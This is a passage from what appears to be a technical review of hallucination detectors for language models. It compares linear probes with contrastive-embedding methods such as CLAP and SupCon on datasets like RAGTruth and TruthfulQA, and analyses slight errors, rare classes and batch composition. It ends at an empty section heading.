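Moving hidden states along the mean shift seems to affect the model's behavior more than moving them along the probe's own direction. In Qwen2.5 7B, Lee and colleagues pushed hidden states along the mean shift and measured how often the model preferred the correct answer on TruthfulQA. The rate differed by 5.8 percentage points between the strongest pushes in opposite directions. When they pushed along the weights of the logistic regression instead, the rate stayed between 32.5% and 33.0%. This agrees with what Marks and Tegmark found for true and false statements.

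### From supplied answers to a model's own

Lee and colleagues also tested linear probes on 25 models with between 0.5 and 70 billion parameters. On TruthfulQA, the AUROC of the best-layer probe rose from 0.865 with Qwen2 0.5B to 0.979 with Llama 3.1 70B. They describe the increase as monotonic within every family, but their table has exceptions. On HaluEval, for example, the AUROC fell from 0.970 to 0.965 between the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1. These tests used supplied answers, as the main comparison did. They included neither CLAP nor the separator vector, so they don't show how trained embeddings compare with linear probes as models grow.

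In the pilot, the mean-shift direction from supplied answers had an AUROC of 0.477 on answers that Qwen2.5 7B Instruct had written. With 447 correct and 370 hallucinated answers, the standard error is about 0.02, so this result is indistinguishable from guessing. The same kind of direction reached 0.815 on supplied answers with the base version of the model, which is a fairer comparison than the full probe's 0.943.

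In the pilot, the direction didn't transfer. Lee and colleagues report no probe trained on generated answers, so the pilot doesn't show that a linear probe fails on them. They also didn't test a learned embedding under the same conditions, so the result isn't evidence that one works better.

Suresh and colleagues did train and test on answers that the models had written. They used two sets of factual questions and one set of multi-step reasoning questions, and labelled each answer by comparing it with a reference. The table shows the average AUROC of CLAP and of a linear probe at the last layer. "Greedy" answers use the most probable token at each step. "Sampled" answers involve random choices, and for those columns the researchers also trained both detectors on sampled answers.

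| Model | Greedy: linear probe | Greedy: CLAP | Sampled: linear probe | Sampled: CLAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 0.777 | 0.781 | 0.888 | 0.899 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.852 | 0.866 | 0.860 | 0.881 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.884 | 0.885 | 0.931 | 0.933 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.702 | 0.727 | 0.734 | 0.765 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.661 | 0.681 | 0.735 | 0.749 |

CLAP beat the last-layer probe every time, by 0.001 to 0.031. This is consistent with the results of Lee and colleagues, in which CLAP beat the last-layer probe by 0.012 and the probes that beat CLAP were at earlier layers. Suresh and colleagues don't report earlier-layer probes for these tests. With Gemma 2B, a linear probe on the output of a single attention head scored 0.735 on greedy answers, which was better than CLAP.

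Suresh and colleagues also tested a simpler detector that uses all the layers. It shrinks each layer's hidden state with a learned matrix, joins the results end to end and applies a linear classifier. As they describe it, the detector has no non-linear step, so it amounts to a linear probe on all the layers. With Llama 7B, it scored 0.827 on trivia questions and 0.870 on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, while CLAP scored 0.820 and 0.866. CLAP's advantage over a last-layer probe may therefore come from using more layers and not from the learned embedding.

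Suresh and colleagues think CLAP's attention mechanism helps it transfer to new data. On questions about which country a city is in, CLAP scored 0.574 after training on the trivia questions and 0.558 after training on the search queries. The linear detector of similar size scored 0.568 and 0.544. These differences are no larger than the variation between training runs, and all four scores are close to chance. In a wider test with 20 pairs of datasets, CLAP's AUROC was between 1.3% and 3.6% higher than that of the best single-layer probe for four models and 1.6% lower for the fifth. They chose the probe's layer on the training domain.

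### A benchmark with shared answers and labels

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 detectors on 17 datasets, using answers from four Llama and Qwen models. GPT-4o-mini labelled each answer by comparing it with reference answers. All detectors used the same answers, labels and training-test split.

None of the benchmark's 16 methods uses a supervised contrastive loss. The benchmark includes linear probes, small neural networks, and two methods, CCS and HaloScope, that use structure in the hidden states and make little use of labels. CCS takes two versions of each example, one presenting the answer as right and the other as wrong, and trains a probe so that its probabilities for the two versions add up to about 1 without both being near 0.5. HaloScope finds the directions in which hidden states vary most, assigns provisional labels from them, and trains a classifier on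 those labels.

The AUROCs below are averages of the published scores over the four models. Perplexity, which needs no training, measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own answer.

| Detector | Type | Questions (8 datasets) | RAGTruth | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP | Logistic regression | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Azaria and Mitchell's | Neural network | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
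| MIND | Neural network | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| PRISM | Neural network, with a guiding prompt | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| CCS | Contrast between two versions | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| HaloScope | Main directions of variation | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Perplexity | No training | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.58 |

The neural networks clearly outperform logistic regression, which seems to contradict the tie on paired examples. The boundary between the classes might be more curved for a model's own answers, as Liang and Wang's results for single tokens also suggest. But the detectors in OpenHalDet used different hidden states, which could also explain the neural networks' lead.

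The logistic regression's input was the hidden state just before the answer concatenated with the one at the answer's second-last token. On RAGTruth, Rathmayr and colleagues found that these positions were poor choices for a linear probe and that averaging hidden states over the response worked much better. MIND's network included that average in its input. With Llama 3.1 8B, the concatenated vector has 8,192 numbers, and Li and colleagues appear to have used the software's default regularization penalty, which is often too weak for so many dimensions.

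The variation in results across models also suggests a problem with the probe's set-up. With Llama 3.1 8B, logistic regression scored 0.81 on the question datasets, the same as Azaria and Mitchell's network. With the other three models, logistic regression scored 0.65 to 0.73, while the network scored 0.74 to 0.81.

The low scores of CCS and HaloScope are weak evidence against learned embeddings, because both methods are meant to work without hallucination labels, while a supervised contrastive loss uses the label of every training example. Li and colleagues do use labels to decide which end of each method's scale means "hallucinated" and to set HaloScope's threshold.

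A detector called "contrastive" may also be a linear probe. The "contrastive probe" in *PARALLAX* (2026) is a logistic regression on h − h′, where h is the hidden state for a response and h′ is the hidden state for a deliberately corrupted copy. It compares the linear scores of the two versions, since w·(h − h′) = w·h − w·h′. With Llama 3.3 70B, it reached an AUROC of 0.710 on TruthfulQA and 0.571 on RAGTruth. Both results combined four kinds of corruption, including swapped names and altered numbers, and each kind alone gave a lower AUROC.

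### An experiment that would change only the loss

None of these studies trains the same network on the same hidden states with and without a contrastive loss. Nonkes and colleagues come closest, but their network's inputs were BERT embeddings of answers without their questions. Mrykhin and Malykh trained both of their detectors with a cross-entropy loss and varied the hidden states instead. *MultiHaluDet* (2026) combines a contrastive loss with three classification losses on fixed hidden states and adds an ensemble of six further classifiers, so its overall score doesn't isolate the effect of the contrastive loss.

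The missing experiment would take little compute, because the language model has to process each output only once. The experimenter would save the hidden states and train the following detectors on them.

| Detector | Trained map | Loss for the map | Final step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | None | None | Logistic regression |
| Network with cross-entropy | One hidden layer | Cross-entropy | Logistic regression |
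| Network with SupCon | The same hidden layer | SupCon | Logistic regression |
| Untrained network | The same hidden layer, random weights | None | Logistic regression |

If the network trained with cross-entropy beats the linear probe, a non-linear map helps. If the network trained with SupCon beats the one trained with cross-entropy, the contrastive loss helps. The untrained network shows how much of any gain comes from adding a non-linear layer without training it. A study that compares only a linear probe with a SupCon network cannot separate these effects.

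All the detectors should use the same tokens and layers, with the layers chosen on validation data. Each detector also needs the same number of tuning attempts. Otherwise, the result could depend on which method was tuned more, as the effect of the penalty in Lee and colleagues' study shows. The penalty is the main setting to tune for the linear probe, and the settings for the SupCon network include the temperature and batch size.

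RAGTruth would suit the experiment because its responses come from real models and its labels from human annotators. All six responses to an input should be in the same data split. Otherwise a detector could be trained on one model's summary of an article and tested on another model's summary of the same article. Running the experiment on paired examples as well would show whether the result depends on who wrote the text.

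The test needs many outputs because the differences are likely to be small. With 400 hallucinated and 400 faithful outputs and an AUROC of about 0.85, the standard error is about 0.014. Two detectors tested on the same outputs tend to make similar mistakes, so the difference between their scores can be estimated more precisely than either score. If the errors in their AUROCs have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference is about 0.009. A true difference of 0.01, similar to CLAP's typical lead over a last-layer probe, would be hard to distinguish from zero. With 3,600 outputs of each kind, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.003. RAGTruth has enough responses for this if cross-validation uses all of them.

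The experimenter should also vary the number and quality of the labels, for example by repeating the experiment with 32, 200 and 1,000 labels, and with a tenth or a fifth of them deliberately reversed. This would test the conditions in which a contrastive loss has the best chance of helping. With many correct labels and balanced classes, there is little reason to expect a large gain from SupCon, because Graf and colleagues proved that SupCon and cross-entropy have the same ideal arrangement of embeddings. A gain is more plausible when some labels are wrong, since their SupCon networks were slower to fit wrong labels.

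## What happens when the error is slight?

An output can be slightly wrong in at least three ways. A long response may contain only a few wrong tokens. A response may differ from a faithful one in a single detail, such as 1923 instead of 1932. Or a sentence may contradict the source without introducing any suspicious name or number, as when a man described as bald at the start of a story gets a haircut at the end. These cases are hard for different reasons, so a detector that catches one may miss another.

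### A few wrong tokens in a long response

Suppose a probe's direction is fixed, so that every token has a score along it. In a faithful response, the scores vary around 0 with standard deviation σ. In a hallucinated response of T tokens, k tokens score higher by δ on average, and the rest score as they would in a faithful response. Each of the k tokens is therefore, on average, δ/σ standard deviations above the faithful mean.

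Averaging over the response shrinks the shift to kδ/T. If the noise is independent from token to token, averaging also shrinks the standard deviation, to σ/√T. The separation between averaged scores is then

(kδ/T) / (σ/√T) = (k/√T) · (δ/σ)

With 5 wrong tokens in 100, the factor k/√T is 5/10, so averaging halves the separation. If the separation for one token is 2, the AUROC is 0.92 for telling a wrong token from a right one, but only 0.76 for the averaged responses. Averaging breaks even at √T wrong tokens, which is 10 in a response of 100 tokens and 20 in one of 400. Above that, averaging helps because it shrinks the noise by a larger factor than the signal.

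Real errors fall on both sides of this line. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) counts 13,277 unbroken stretches of hallucinated text in RAGTruth, with a median length of 5 tokens and a mean of 9.4. The responses average about 129 tokens, so a single stretch of 5 gives a factor of 0.44. But many hallucinated responses contain more than one stretch. Since 43.1% of responses are hallucinated, these counts imply that a hallucinated response has about 16 wrong tokens on average, which gives a factor of 1.4. This may be why averaging worked well for Rathmayr and colleagues on RAGTruth, even though many of the errors are short.

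The noise is unlikely to be independent, because the tokens of one response share a topic and a style. Averaging can't remove variation that all the tokens have in common. If every pair of tokens has a correlation of ρ, the factor becomes

k / √(T(1 + (T − 1)ρ))

With 5 wrong tokens in 100 and a correlation of only 0.1 between every pair of tokens, the factor falls from 0.5 to 0.15, and the AUROC in the example falls from 0.76 to 0.58. The factor falls less, to about 0.29, if the correlation is 0.5 between adjacent tokens and halves with each further step.

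The calculation may be too pessimistic in one respect. A wrong date can also shift the hidden states of the words after it, which would make k larger than the number of tokens annotators marked.

### Scoring each token

A detector can avoid diluting a slight error by scoring every token and using the highest score instead of the average. However, the highest of 100 faithful scores is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean by chance. With independent noise and 5 wrong tokens in 100, each shifted by 2 standard deviations, the highest score gives an AUROC of about 0.85, compared with 0.76 for the average. If the shift is only 1 standard deviation, the highest score gives 0.60 and the average gives 0.64. Using the highest score therefore works better only when the probe separates wrong tokens from faithful ones fairly reliably.

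*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) trained probes to find invented names, dates and citations in long answers. A Claude model used web search to label each entity (a name, date or citation) as supported or not. The probe computes a probability for every token from the token's hidden state at a late layer, and an entity's score is the highest probability among its tokens.

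Even within an entity, only some tokens may be wrong. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the final token, "02", is wrong, but the label covers the whole phrase. Obeso and colleagues therefore combined the ordinary cross-entropy loss for each token with a cross-entropy loss for the highest-scoring token in each entity. Training gradually moves all the weight from the first loss to the second. By the end, the loss is low when at least one token in each hallucinated entity scores high and every token in each supported entity scores low.

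They also trained a version with LoRA adapters in the layers below the probe. The adapters change the hidden states to suit the task, so this version is a kind of learned embedding, though its loss is not contrastive. The table gives AUROCs.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B, linear | Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA | Llama 3.3 70B, linear | Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.854 | 0.894 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
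| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.856 | 0.896 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.918 | 0.965 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| MATH (mathematical reasoning) | 0.845 | 0.885 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

On LongFact, semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, reached AUROCs of only 0.719 and 0.714. Adding LoRA adapters to the linear probes raised their AUROC on long answers by 0.03 to 0.04. With a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of supported entities, the linear probes caught 59% and 65% of the hallucinated entities on LongFact, and the probes with adapters caught 68% and 72%.

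Except on MATH, these scores are for entities whose position is already known. Detecting whether a response contains an error anywhere is harder, because every entity could trigger a false alarm. If a response contains 30 correct entities, each with an independent 10% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 96%. The labels are also noisy. When Obeso and colleagues planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, their labelling procedure found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

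Probes for long answers seem to need long answers in their training data. When Obeso and colleagues trained linear probes only on short trivia answers, the probes scored about 0.10 lower on LongFact than probes trained on long answers, no matter how much trivia data they used. Probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 lower on short answers than probes trained on short ones.

Averaging over a long text dilutes the signal from hallucinated entities, because they make up such a small share of it. Liang and Wang argue that this small share is why linear probes struggle with long texts, but the linear boundary doesn't cause the dilution. Obeso and colleagues' linear probes don't average, and they do fairly well on long texts. A non-linear network could still help for other reasons.

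*CORTEX* (2026) describes a compromise between averaging over all tokens and relying on one. Its detector scores each token with a small neural network and then smooths the scores, on the assumption that neighbouring tokens tend to share a label. This assumption fits RAGTruth, where 90% of tokens that follow a hallucinated token are also hallucinated, compared with 0.6% of those that follow a faithful one.

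Such smoothing suits long errors, such as an invented clause, but can erase a single wrong digit. At RAGTruth's rates, a token between two faithful ones is about 1,700 times less likely to be hallucinated than faithful before its score is considered, so that one score must favour hallucination by a factor of about 1,700 to overcome the odds. A run of five hallucinated tokens starts at odds of about 2,500 to 1 against, but if the five scores are independent evidence, each needs to favour hallucination by a factor of only about 5. About one in ten of RAGTruth's hallucinated stretches is a single token.

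### One changed detail

Changing a detail may barely change the embedding of even a short text. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about grants that differ only in the words "very well". Their embeddings had a cosine similarity of 0.96. Negating one sentence reversed its meaning but raised the similarity to 0.98. *Studying Disinformation Narratives on Social Media with LLMs and Semantic Similarity* (2025) reports that a similarity model also tended to overrate the similarity of sentences with the same structure but different dates.

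Sinha's detector made no false alarms on swapped answers but flagged every faithful answer in HaluEval. GPT-4o-mini, asked to judge the same kind of HaluEval answers, wrongly flagged only 7% of the faithful ones. Sinha's detector sets its threshold by conformal prediction, scoring about 600 known hallucinated outputs and choosing a threshold that flags roughly 95% of them. It should then flag a similar share of new hallucinations of the same kind.

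A detector can perform better than chance even if its false positive rate is 100% at very high recall. Suppose 80% of hallucinated outputs score above every faithful output, and the other 20% score below every faithful output. The AUROC is 0.80, and a threshold that catches 80% of the hallucinations raises no false alarms. But catching 95% requires a threshold low enough to flag every faithful output too.

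The second version of Sinha's paper reports an AUROC on HaluEval of 0.72 for the embedding score and 0.81 for an entailment model, a classifier that estimates whether one text follows from another. On a scale from 0 to 1, the entailment model gave faithful answers an average score of 0.93 and hallucinated answers an average of 0.42. But some hallucinated answers scored close to 1, so catching 95% of all hallucinated answers required flagging every answer that scored below about 0.999, including nearly all the faithful ones.

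Another version of the paper states that the false positive rate on real hallucinations stays above 90% at every operating point. That can be true only at high recall targets, because the false positive rate averaged over all levels of recall equals 1 minus the AUROC, or 0.28 for the embedding score.

The comparison with GPT-4o-mini is also uneven, because the judge gives a yes-or-no answer and has no threshold to adjust. The confidence interval for its 7% false positive rate matches a sample of 100 faithful answers. If the other 100 test answers were hallucinated, the judge's F1 of 0.91 implies that it caught about 89% of them, not 95%. The judge, with an AUROC of 0.94, still looks much better than the embedding score. But the embedding model had learned only similarity of meaning, so its failure is weak evidence about embeddings trained on hallucination labels.

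### Angles between question, source and answer

Several researchers have tried to improve detection with ready-made embeddings by measuring their geometry in other ways. *Semantic Grounding Index* (Marin, 2025) divides the angle between the answer and the question by the angle between the answer and the source. If an answer is 60 degrees from the question and 40 degrees from the source, the index is 1.5. A value below 1 means the answer is closer to the question than to the source, as it might be if the model had not used the source.

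The index reached AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.82 on HaluEval across five embedding models. On TruthfulQA, which has no source passages, the angle to the question alone gave an AUROC of 0.478. Marin concludes that the angles measure whether an answer engages with the topic, not whether it is accurate. The two bridge summaries would have almost the same index.

For a follow-up paper, *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, Marín (2026) had one non-expert answer 212 questions from memory and compared these wrong answers with correct ones of similar length. The correct answer was closer to the question in 69% to 78% of the pairs, depending on the embedding model. Detection was 57% in fields where answers, such as explanations of a programming command, follow a fixed template, and 88% in fields where a wrong answer tends to bring in vocabulary from a neighbouring subject.

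The HaluEval results in these two papers are hard to reconcile. In the first, hallucinated answers lie closer to the question than correct ones do, while in the second the correct answer is closer in 88% to 97% of pairs. The second paper also reports an AUROC of 0.941 for plain cosine similarity on HaluEval, far above Sinha's 0.72, although Sinha compared each answer with its source and used a different embedding model.

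Marín argues that no detector based on these angles can separate a right answer from a wrong one in the same wording, but describes a formal proof as an open problem. Evidence from translation suggests that embeddings sometimes preserve the difference. *Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection* (2026) tests whether five embedding models place a correct translation closer to the original than a wrong one. One model did so in 98.7% of cases with a wrong date or time and 96.7% with a wrong number, but in only 60% with a wrong pronoun.

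The margin in such comparisons can be tiny. In the model where it was smallest, the correct translation's similarity was higher by 0.0095 on average. That can be enough to choose between two versions of one sentence, but a hallucination detector is usually given only one version and has to apply the same threshold to every source. If similarities varied between sentences with a standard deviation of 0.05, a margin of 0.0095 would give an AUROC of only 0.55.

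Other geometric measures have weaker support as detectors. *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry* (Korun, 2026) proposes three types of hallucination based on how token embeddings group together. Korun runs no detection test and notes that opposites such as "hot" and "cold" often share a group. A companion study, *From Prerequisites to Predictions* (2026), used prompts designed to make GPT-2 produce each type. Correlation between tokens of the same prompt entirely explained the differences in angle, which had looked significant when every token was counted as a separate observation. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues, 2026) found that different geometric measures of a model's internal states respond to different kinds of hallucination.

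### Can contrastive training make a small difference large?

In principle, a contrastive loss is well suited to slight errors, because it pushes hardest on the negatives closest to the anchor. Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, tested this on 83,263 triplets. The anchor is a short text, the positive is a longer rewrite that keeps the facts, and the negative is a near-copy with one fact changed, such as magnesium replaced by beryllium. A language model wrote the positives and negatives. The loss, a form of InfoNCE with a temperature of 0.05, also uses the other texts in the batch as negatives.

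Before training, the average cosine with the anchor was 0.827 for the rewrite and 0.992 for the near-copy. At this temperature, the difference of 0.165 gives the near-copy about 27 times (e^3.3) the weight of the rewrite. Ignoring the other texts in the batch, the near-copy therefore has 96% of the total weight, and the loss pushes it away from the anchor almost as strongly as it can.

Training raised the share of test triplets in which the rewrite was closer than the near-copy from 0.42% to 29.37%, but most triplets were still in the wrong order. The average margin nevertheless turned positive, at 0.033, so the margins of a minority must have risen a lot. The test is unusually hard, because the rewrites average 574 words and the near-copies 116, and the encoder has to ignore a large difference in style while responding to a small difference in fact. A detector that compares summaries of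 similar length wouldn't have this handicap.

The training also made the embedding worse at judging real summaries. On SummEval, a set of 1,600 summaries with expert ratings, the correlation between source-summary similarity and factual consistency fell from 0.206 to 0.020. Adeola suggests that the model learned to penalise omissions, because every positive example in training kept all the facts. The similarity score for one accurate football summary that left out some of the article's details fell from 0.91 to 0.45, while the score for a summary that combined the right players with false claims rose from 0.41 to 0.89.

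A strong push to separate two embeddings can fail because the hidden states barely differ. Suppose they differ by 0.01, and only in the direction that reflects the date. To place the embeddings a distance of 1 apart, a linear map has to stretch that direction a hundredfold, which amplifies any noise in that direction just as much. This requires large weights, but gradient descent tends to find simpler solutions.

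Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) studied this simplicity bias in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* They proved that in contrastive learning without labels, the simplest solution (the one with the smallest weights) can drop the feature that matters, which they call feature suppression. If the embedding is too small to hold every feature, this solution keeps those that vary most. Suppose topic has a variance of 4, writing style 2 and factual agreement 0.04. An embedding with room for only two features would keep topic and style and lose factual agreement.

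A larger embedding solves that problem, but suppression can still occur if the positives preserve an irrelevant feature better than the relevant one. For example, a paraphrase always keeps the topic but may blur a detail, so an encoder could match paraphrases by topic alone. Lin and colleagues' detector, CPIL, guards against this because its negatives are claims about the same document, so the encoder can't tell them apart by topic.

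In Xue and colleagues' analysis, the labels SupCon uses make the encoder learn the feature that separates the classes, even when that feature is hard to learn. The theory therefore doesn't predict that SupCon will suppress a faint sign of hallucination. The simplest solution does lose the differences between subclasses. When Xue and colleagues trained an image network on 20 broad classes, its embedding at first separated the finer categories within each class, but later merged them. Adding a loss that doesn't use labels raised accuracy on the finer categories from 26.1% to 41.4%.

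The theory assumes that one feature distinguishes all members of a class. Hallucinated outputs may not share such a feature, since a wrong date and an invented engineer may have little in common in the hidden states. An encoder could quickly learn the signs of obvious errors but memorise the slight ones, which wouldn't help it detect slight errors in new text. But this extrapolates from the theory, whose proofs cover linear maps and balanced data.

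Only the push on near-copies has been tested directly on text with factual errors, and the errors in Adeola's data were written deliberately for the dataset. Yamada and Arase's results on sparse hallucinations in RAGTruth don't isolate the effect of the triplet loss. Xue and colleagues tested the other effect, feature suppression, on images. The experiment proposed in the previous section could test it on hallucinations if its results were also broken down by the number of wrong tokens. If suppression matters, the SupCon network should fall behind the cross-entropy network mainly on the slightest errors.

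### Contradictions without new words

Dilution doesn't explain why logical contradictions are hard to detect. To test whether contradictions can be detected, O'Neill and colleagues built ContraTales, a set of 2,000 short stories. The first sentence of each story states a fact, such as that Jack has been bald for ten years or that Sarah is allergic to peanuts. The final sentence, several sentences later, either fits or contradicts that fact. The probe uses only the final full stop, so it doesn't average across tokens.

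The probe scored an F1 of 0.75 with Gemma-2-9B as the observer, well below its scores on news summaries. If half of the endings are contradictory, flagging every ending would give 0.67. Counting words that don't appear in the story gave 0.66, and looking for new names gave 0.55. Lookback Lens, the attention-based method that came second on news, scored 0.48.

A probe can only use what the observer model has computed. To detect the problem with Jack's haircut, the observer has to connect the haircut with hair, and then with the first sentence. Larger models are usually better at such inferences, and with Gemma-2-27B the F1 rose to 0.84. A contrastive loss applied to the same hidden states would have the same limit.

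Obeso and colleagues describe a related gap in their method. Many factual errors assert a false relation between real people or places, so there is no invented entity to flag. Their labelling procedure sometimes marks a longer phrase instead, but they don't claim to detect such errors reliably.

O'Neill and colleagues also improved the observer without further hallucination labels by fine-tuning it on 1,000 correct endings from ContraTales. After they refitted the probe, the F1 for Gemma-2-9B rose from 0.75 to 0.89. They attribute the gain to a sharper internal distinction between supported and unsupported statements. A simpler explanation may be that the probe detected which endings the observer had already seen. If half of the 2,000 stories have correct endings, the fine-tuning included all of them, even those in the probe's test data, and no contradictory ones.

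## What happens when one class is rare?

Hallucinated outputs are common in most of the tests described so far. They make up 43.1% of RAGTruth's responses and about half of many paired test sets. A good model answering ordinary requests may hallucinate much less often. Suppose it hallucinates in 2% of its outputs, and a detector has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%. Of 10,000 outputs, 200 are hallucinated, and the detector flags 180 of them. It also flags 980 of the 9,800 faithful outputs. Only 180 of its 1,160 flags are correct, a precision of about 16%.

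With prevalence π, recall r and false positive rate f, the general formula is

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

The table applies it to the same detector at different prevalences. The 9.3% row matches GPT-4's test responses in RAGTruth.

| Prevalence | Precision | F1 | Accuracy of never flagging anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0.90 | 50% |
| 43.1% | 87% | 0.89 | 56.9% |
| 9.3% | 48% | 0.63 | 90.7% |
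| 2% | 16% | 0.26 | 98% |
| 0.5% | 4% | 0.08 | 99.5% |

Accuracy is a poor guide when hallucinations are rare. The detector classifies about 90% of outputs correctly at every prevalence, but at 2% prevalence a program that never flags anything is correct 98% of the time. To reach 50% precision at that prevalence with the same recall, the detector would need a false positive rate of about 1.8%.

The AUROC is the same in every row because recall depends only on the hallucinated outputs and the false positive rate only on the faithful ones. The proportion of hallucinated outputs does affect how precisely a test can measure the AUROC. If the true value is 0.90 and the test has 1,000 outputs, the standard error is about 0.010 when half of them are hallucinated and about 0.046 when only 20 are.

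### Precision-recall curves

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall as the threshold falls and the detector flags more outputs. The area under the curve is 1 for a perfect detector. For a detector that guesses at random, it equals the prevalence, the fraction of outputs that are hallucinated, so an area of 0.30 is poor when half of the outputs are hallucinated and good when 2% are.

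If the scores in each class are normally distributed with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.90 corresponds to an area under the precision-recall curve of about 0.90 when positives make up 50% of the examples, and about 0.30 when they make up 2%.

In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) trained classifiers on hidden states to find the first token of each hallucinated stretch. In their main test, 265 of 10,985 tokens (2.4%) were such first tokens. A neural network that scored each token separately had an AUROC of 0.900 but an area under the precision-recall curve of only 0.330. At its chosen threshold, it found 39% of the first tokens with a precision of 32%. The calculation with normal distributions also gives an area of 0.33 at this AUROC and prevalence, so the low area is what we should expect from a detector with an AUROC of 0.90 when these tokens are so rare.

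AUROC and precision-recall area can rank detectors differently. When Gupta and Buscaldi replaced their selected layers with a random set, the network's AUROC fell from 0.900 to 0.854, but its precision-recall area rose from 0.330 to 0.380. The precision-recall area depends mostly on the highest-scoring tokens, which a person checking the flags would see first.

A single point on the curve can mislead when one class has very few examples. In a second test, with responses by Mistral 7B, only 57 of 11,914 tokens began a hallucinated stretch. One detector had a precision of 100% and a recall of 2%, which means it correctly flagged one token and flagged no others.

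### Tests in which correct outputs are rare

The share of hallucinated words varies widely between datasets. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) combined six datasets in which people had marked these words. The share ranged from 3% in RAGTruth's summaries to 47% in an older set of summaries, 91% of which contained at least one hallucinated word.

Sometimes the correct outputs are the rare class. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, asked nine open models for academic references from memory and checked 108,000 of them. Only 3% to 20% of the author lists were right, depending on the model and the number of references requested. For Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, asked for 15 references at a time, the figure was 13.1%. Flagging all of these author lists as wrong would give a precision of 87% and an F1 of 0.93 without distinguishing right lists from wrong ones. Chen and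 colleagues avoided this problem by giving their linear probes equal numbers of right and wrong examples and reporting AUROC, which reached 0.935 for authors at the best layer.

F1 can also be high because it is calculated for the common class. *HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani et al., 2026) detects objects that a vision-language model mentions in an image caption but that aren't in the image. About 85% of the mentioned objects are in the image. The reported F1 of 0.941 is for identifying these correct objects, and labelling every object correct would give about 0.92. The published precision and recall imply that the detector catches about 57% of hallucinated objects with a precision of about 71%, for an F1 of about 0.64.

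### Batches without a pair

A rare class affects contrastive training more directly than it affects a probe, because SupCon learns from comparisons within a batch. It can pull the embeddings of two hallucinated outputs together only if both outputs are in the same batch.

Suppose 2% of the training outputs are hallucinated and each batch has 128 randomly chosen outputs. A batch then has a 7.5% chance (0.98¹²⁸) of containing no hallucinated output and a 19.7% chance (128 × 0.02 × 0.98¹²⁷) of containing exactly one, so about 27% of batches have no pair of hallucinated outputs. This share is 87% for batches of 32 and 3.5% for batches of 256.

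If a batch contains only one hallucinated output, that output has no positives. SupCon's formula would then divide by zero, so training has to skip the output as an anchor, though it still serves as a negative for the faithful outputs. When a batch contains a few hallucinated outputs, the comparisons are still unbalanced. With three in a batch of 128, each hallucinated output has 2 positives and 125 negatives, while each faithful output has 124 positives and 3 negatives.

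The simplest solution is to fill each batch with a fixed number of examples from each class. *K-SENSE* (2026), which classifies social media posts for signs of mental illness, does this and gives the contrastive loss less weight when a batch has fewer positive pairs than expected. Its loss combines SupCon with cross-entropy. Even with these batches, representations collapsed on both of its datasets when SupCon had more than 40% of the weight.

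### How SupCon fails on imbalanced images

The most thorough study of SupCon with a rare class, by Mildenberger and colleagues, uses images rather than text. They trained networks to tell oaks from a group of flowering plants, bees from wasps, and hoofed animals from carnivores. For each pair, they made one class 50%, 5% or 1% of the training images and kept the total number of images constant. They then froze each SupCon network, fitted a linear classifier on a small balanced set, and tested it on balanced data.

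The scores below are balanced accuracy, the average of the recall on the two classes, so guessing gives 50%. With equal classes, SupCon reached 93.7% on plants, 93.3% on insects and 80.8% on animals. With a 5% minority it fell to between 54% and 63%, and with a 1% minority to between 54% and 57%. The embedding itself had lost most of the difference between the classes. A badly placed threshold can't explain the fall, because the final classifier was trained on balanced data.

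The table gives averages over the three pairs, including several remedies.

| Training method | 50% minority | 5% minority | 1% minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy with class weights | 78.1% | 62.2% | 60.1% |
| SupCon | 89.3% | 57.7% | 55.9% |
| SupCon with balanced class contributions | 91.6% | 80.5% | 68.5% |
| SupCon with three positives per anchor | 87.4% | 81.8% | 75.2% |
| Supervised Minority | – | 83.5% | 79.8% |
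| Supervised Prototypes | 90.3% | 83.0% | 76.7% |

SupCon starts to do worse than cross-entropy when the minority class shrinks to somewhere between 10% and 7.5% of the data, according to a curve in the supplement that averages the three pairs. The main text puts the crossover nearer 20%. The minority share in RAGTruth as a whole is above both estimates, but a detector trained on the unbalanced outputs of a model that hallucinates 2% of the time would be well inside the range where SupCon failed.

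The comparison with cross-entropy is uneven in two ways. The cross-entropy loss had class weights to compensate for the imbalance, while SupCon had none. But cross-entropy trailed SupCon by more than 10 points even on balanced data, although Graf and colleagues found the two losses nearly equal on small images. This suggests that the cross-entropy baseline was weak, and a stronger one would probably overtake SupCon at a milder imbalance.

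Results on medical images were similar. On heart scans in which 4% of patients had an infarction, SupCon's AUROC was 0.619, against 0.724 for weighted cross-entropy. On three datasets where the minority class made up 21% to 37% of the data, SupCon did as well or better.

### Why the embeddings stay together

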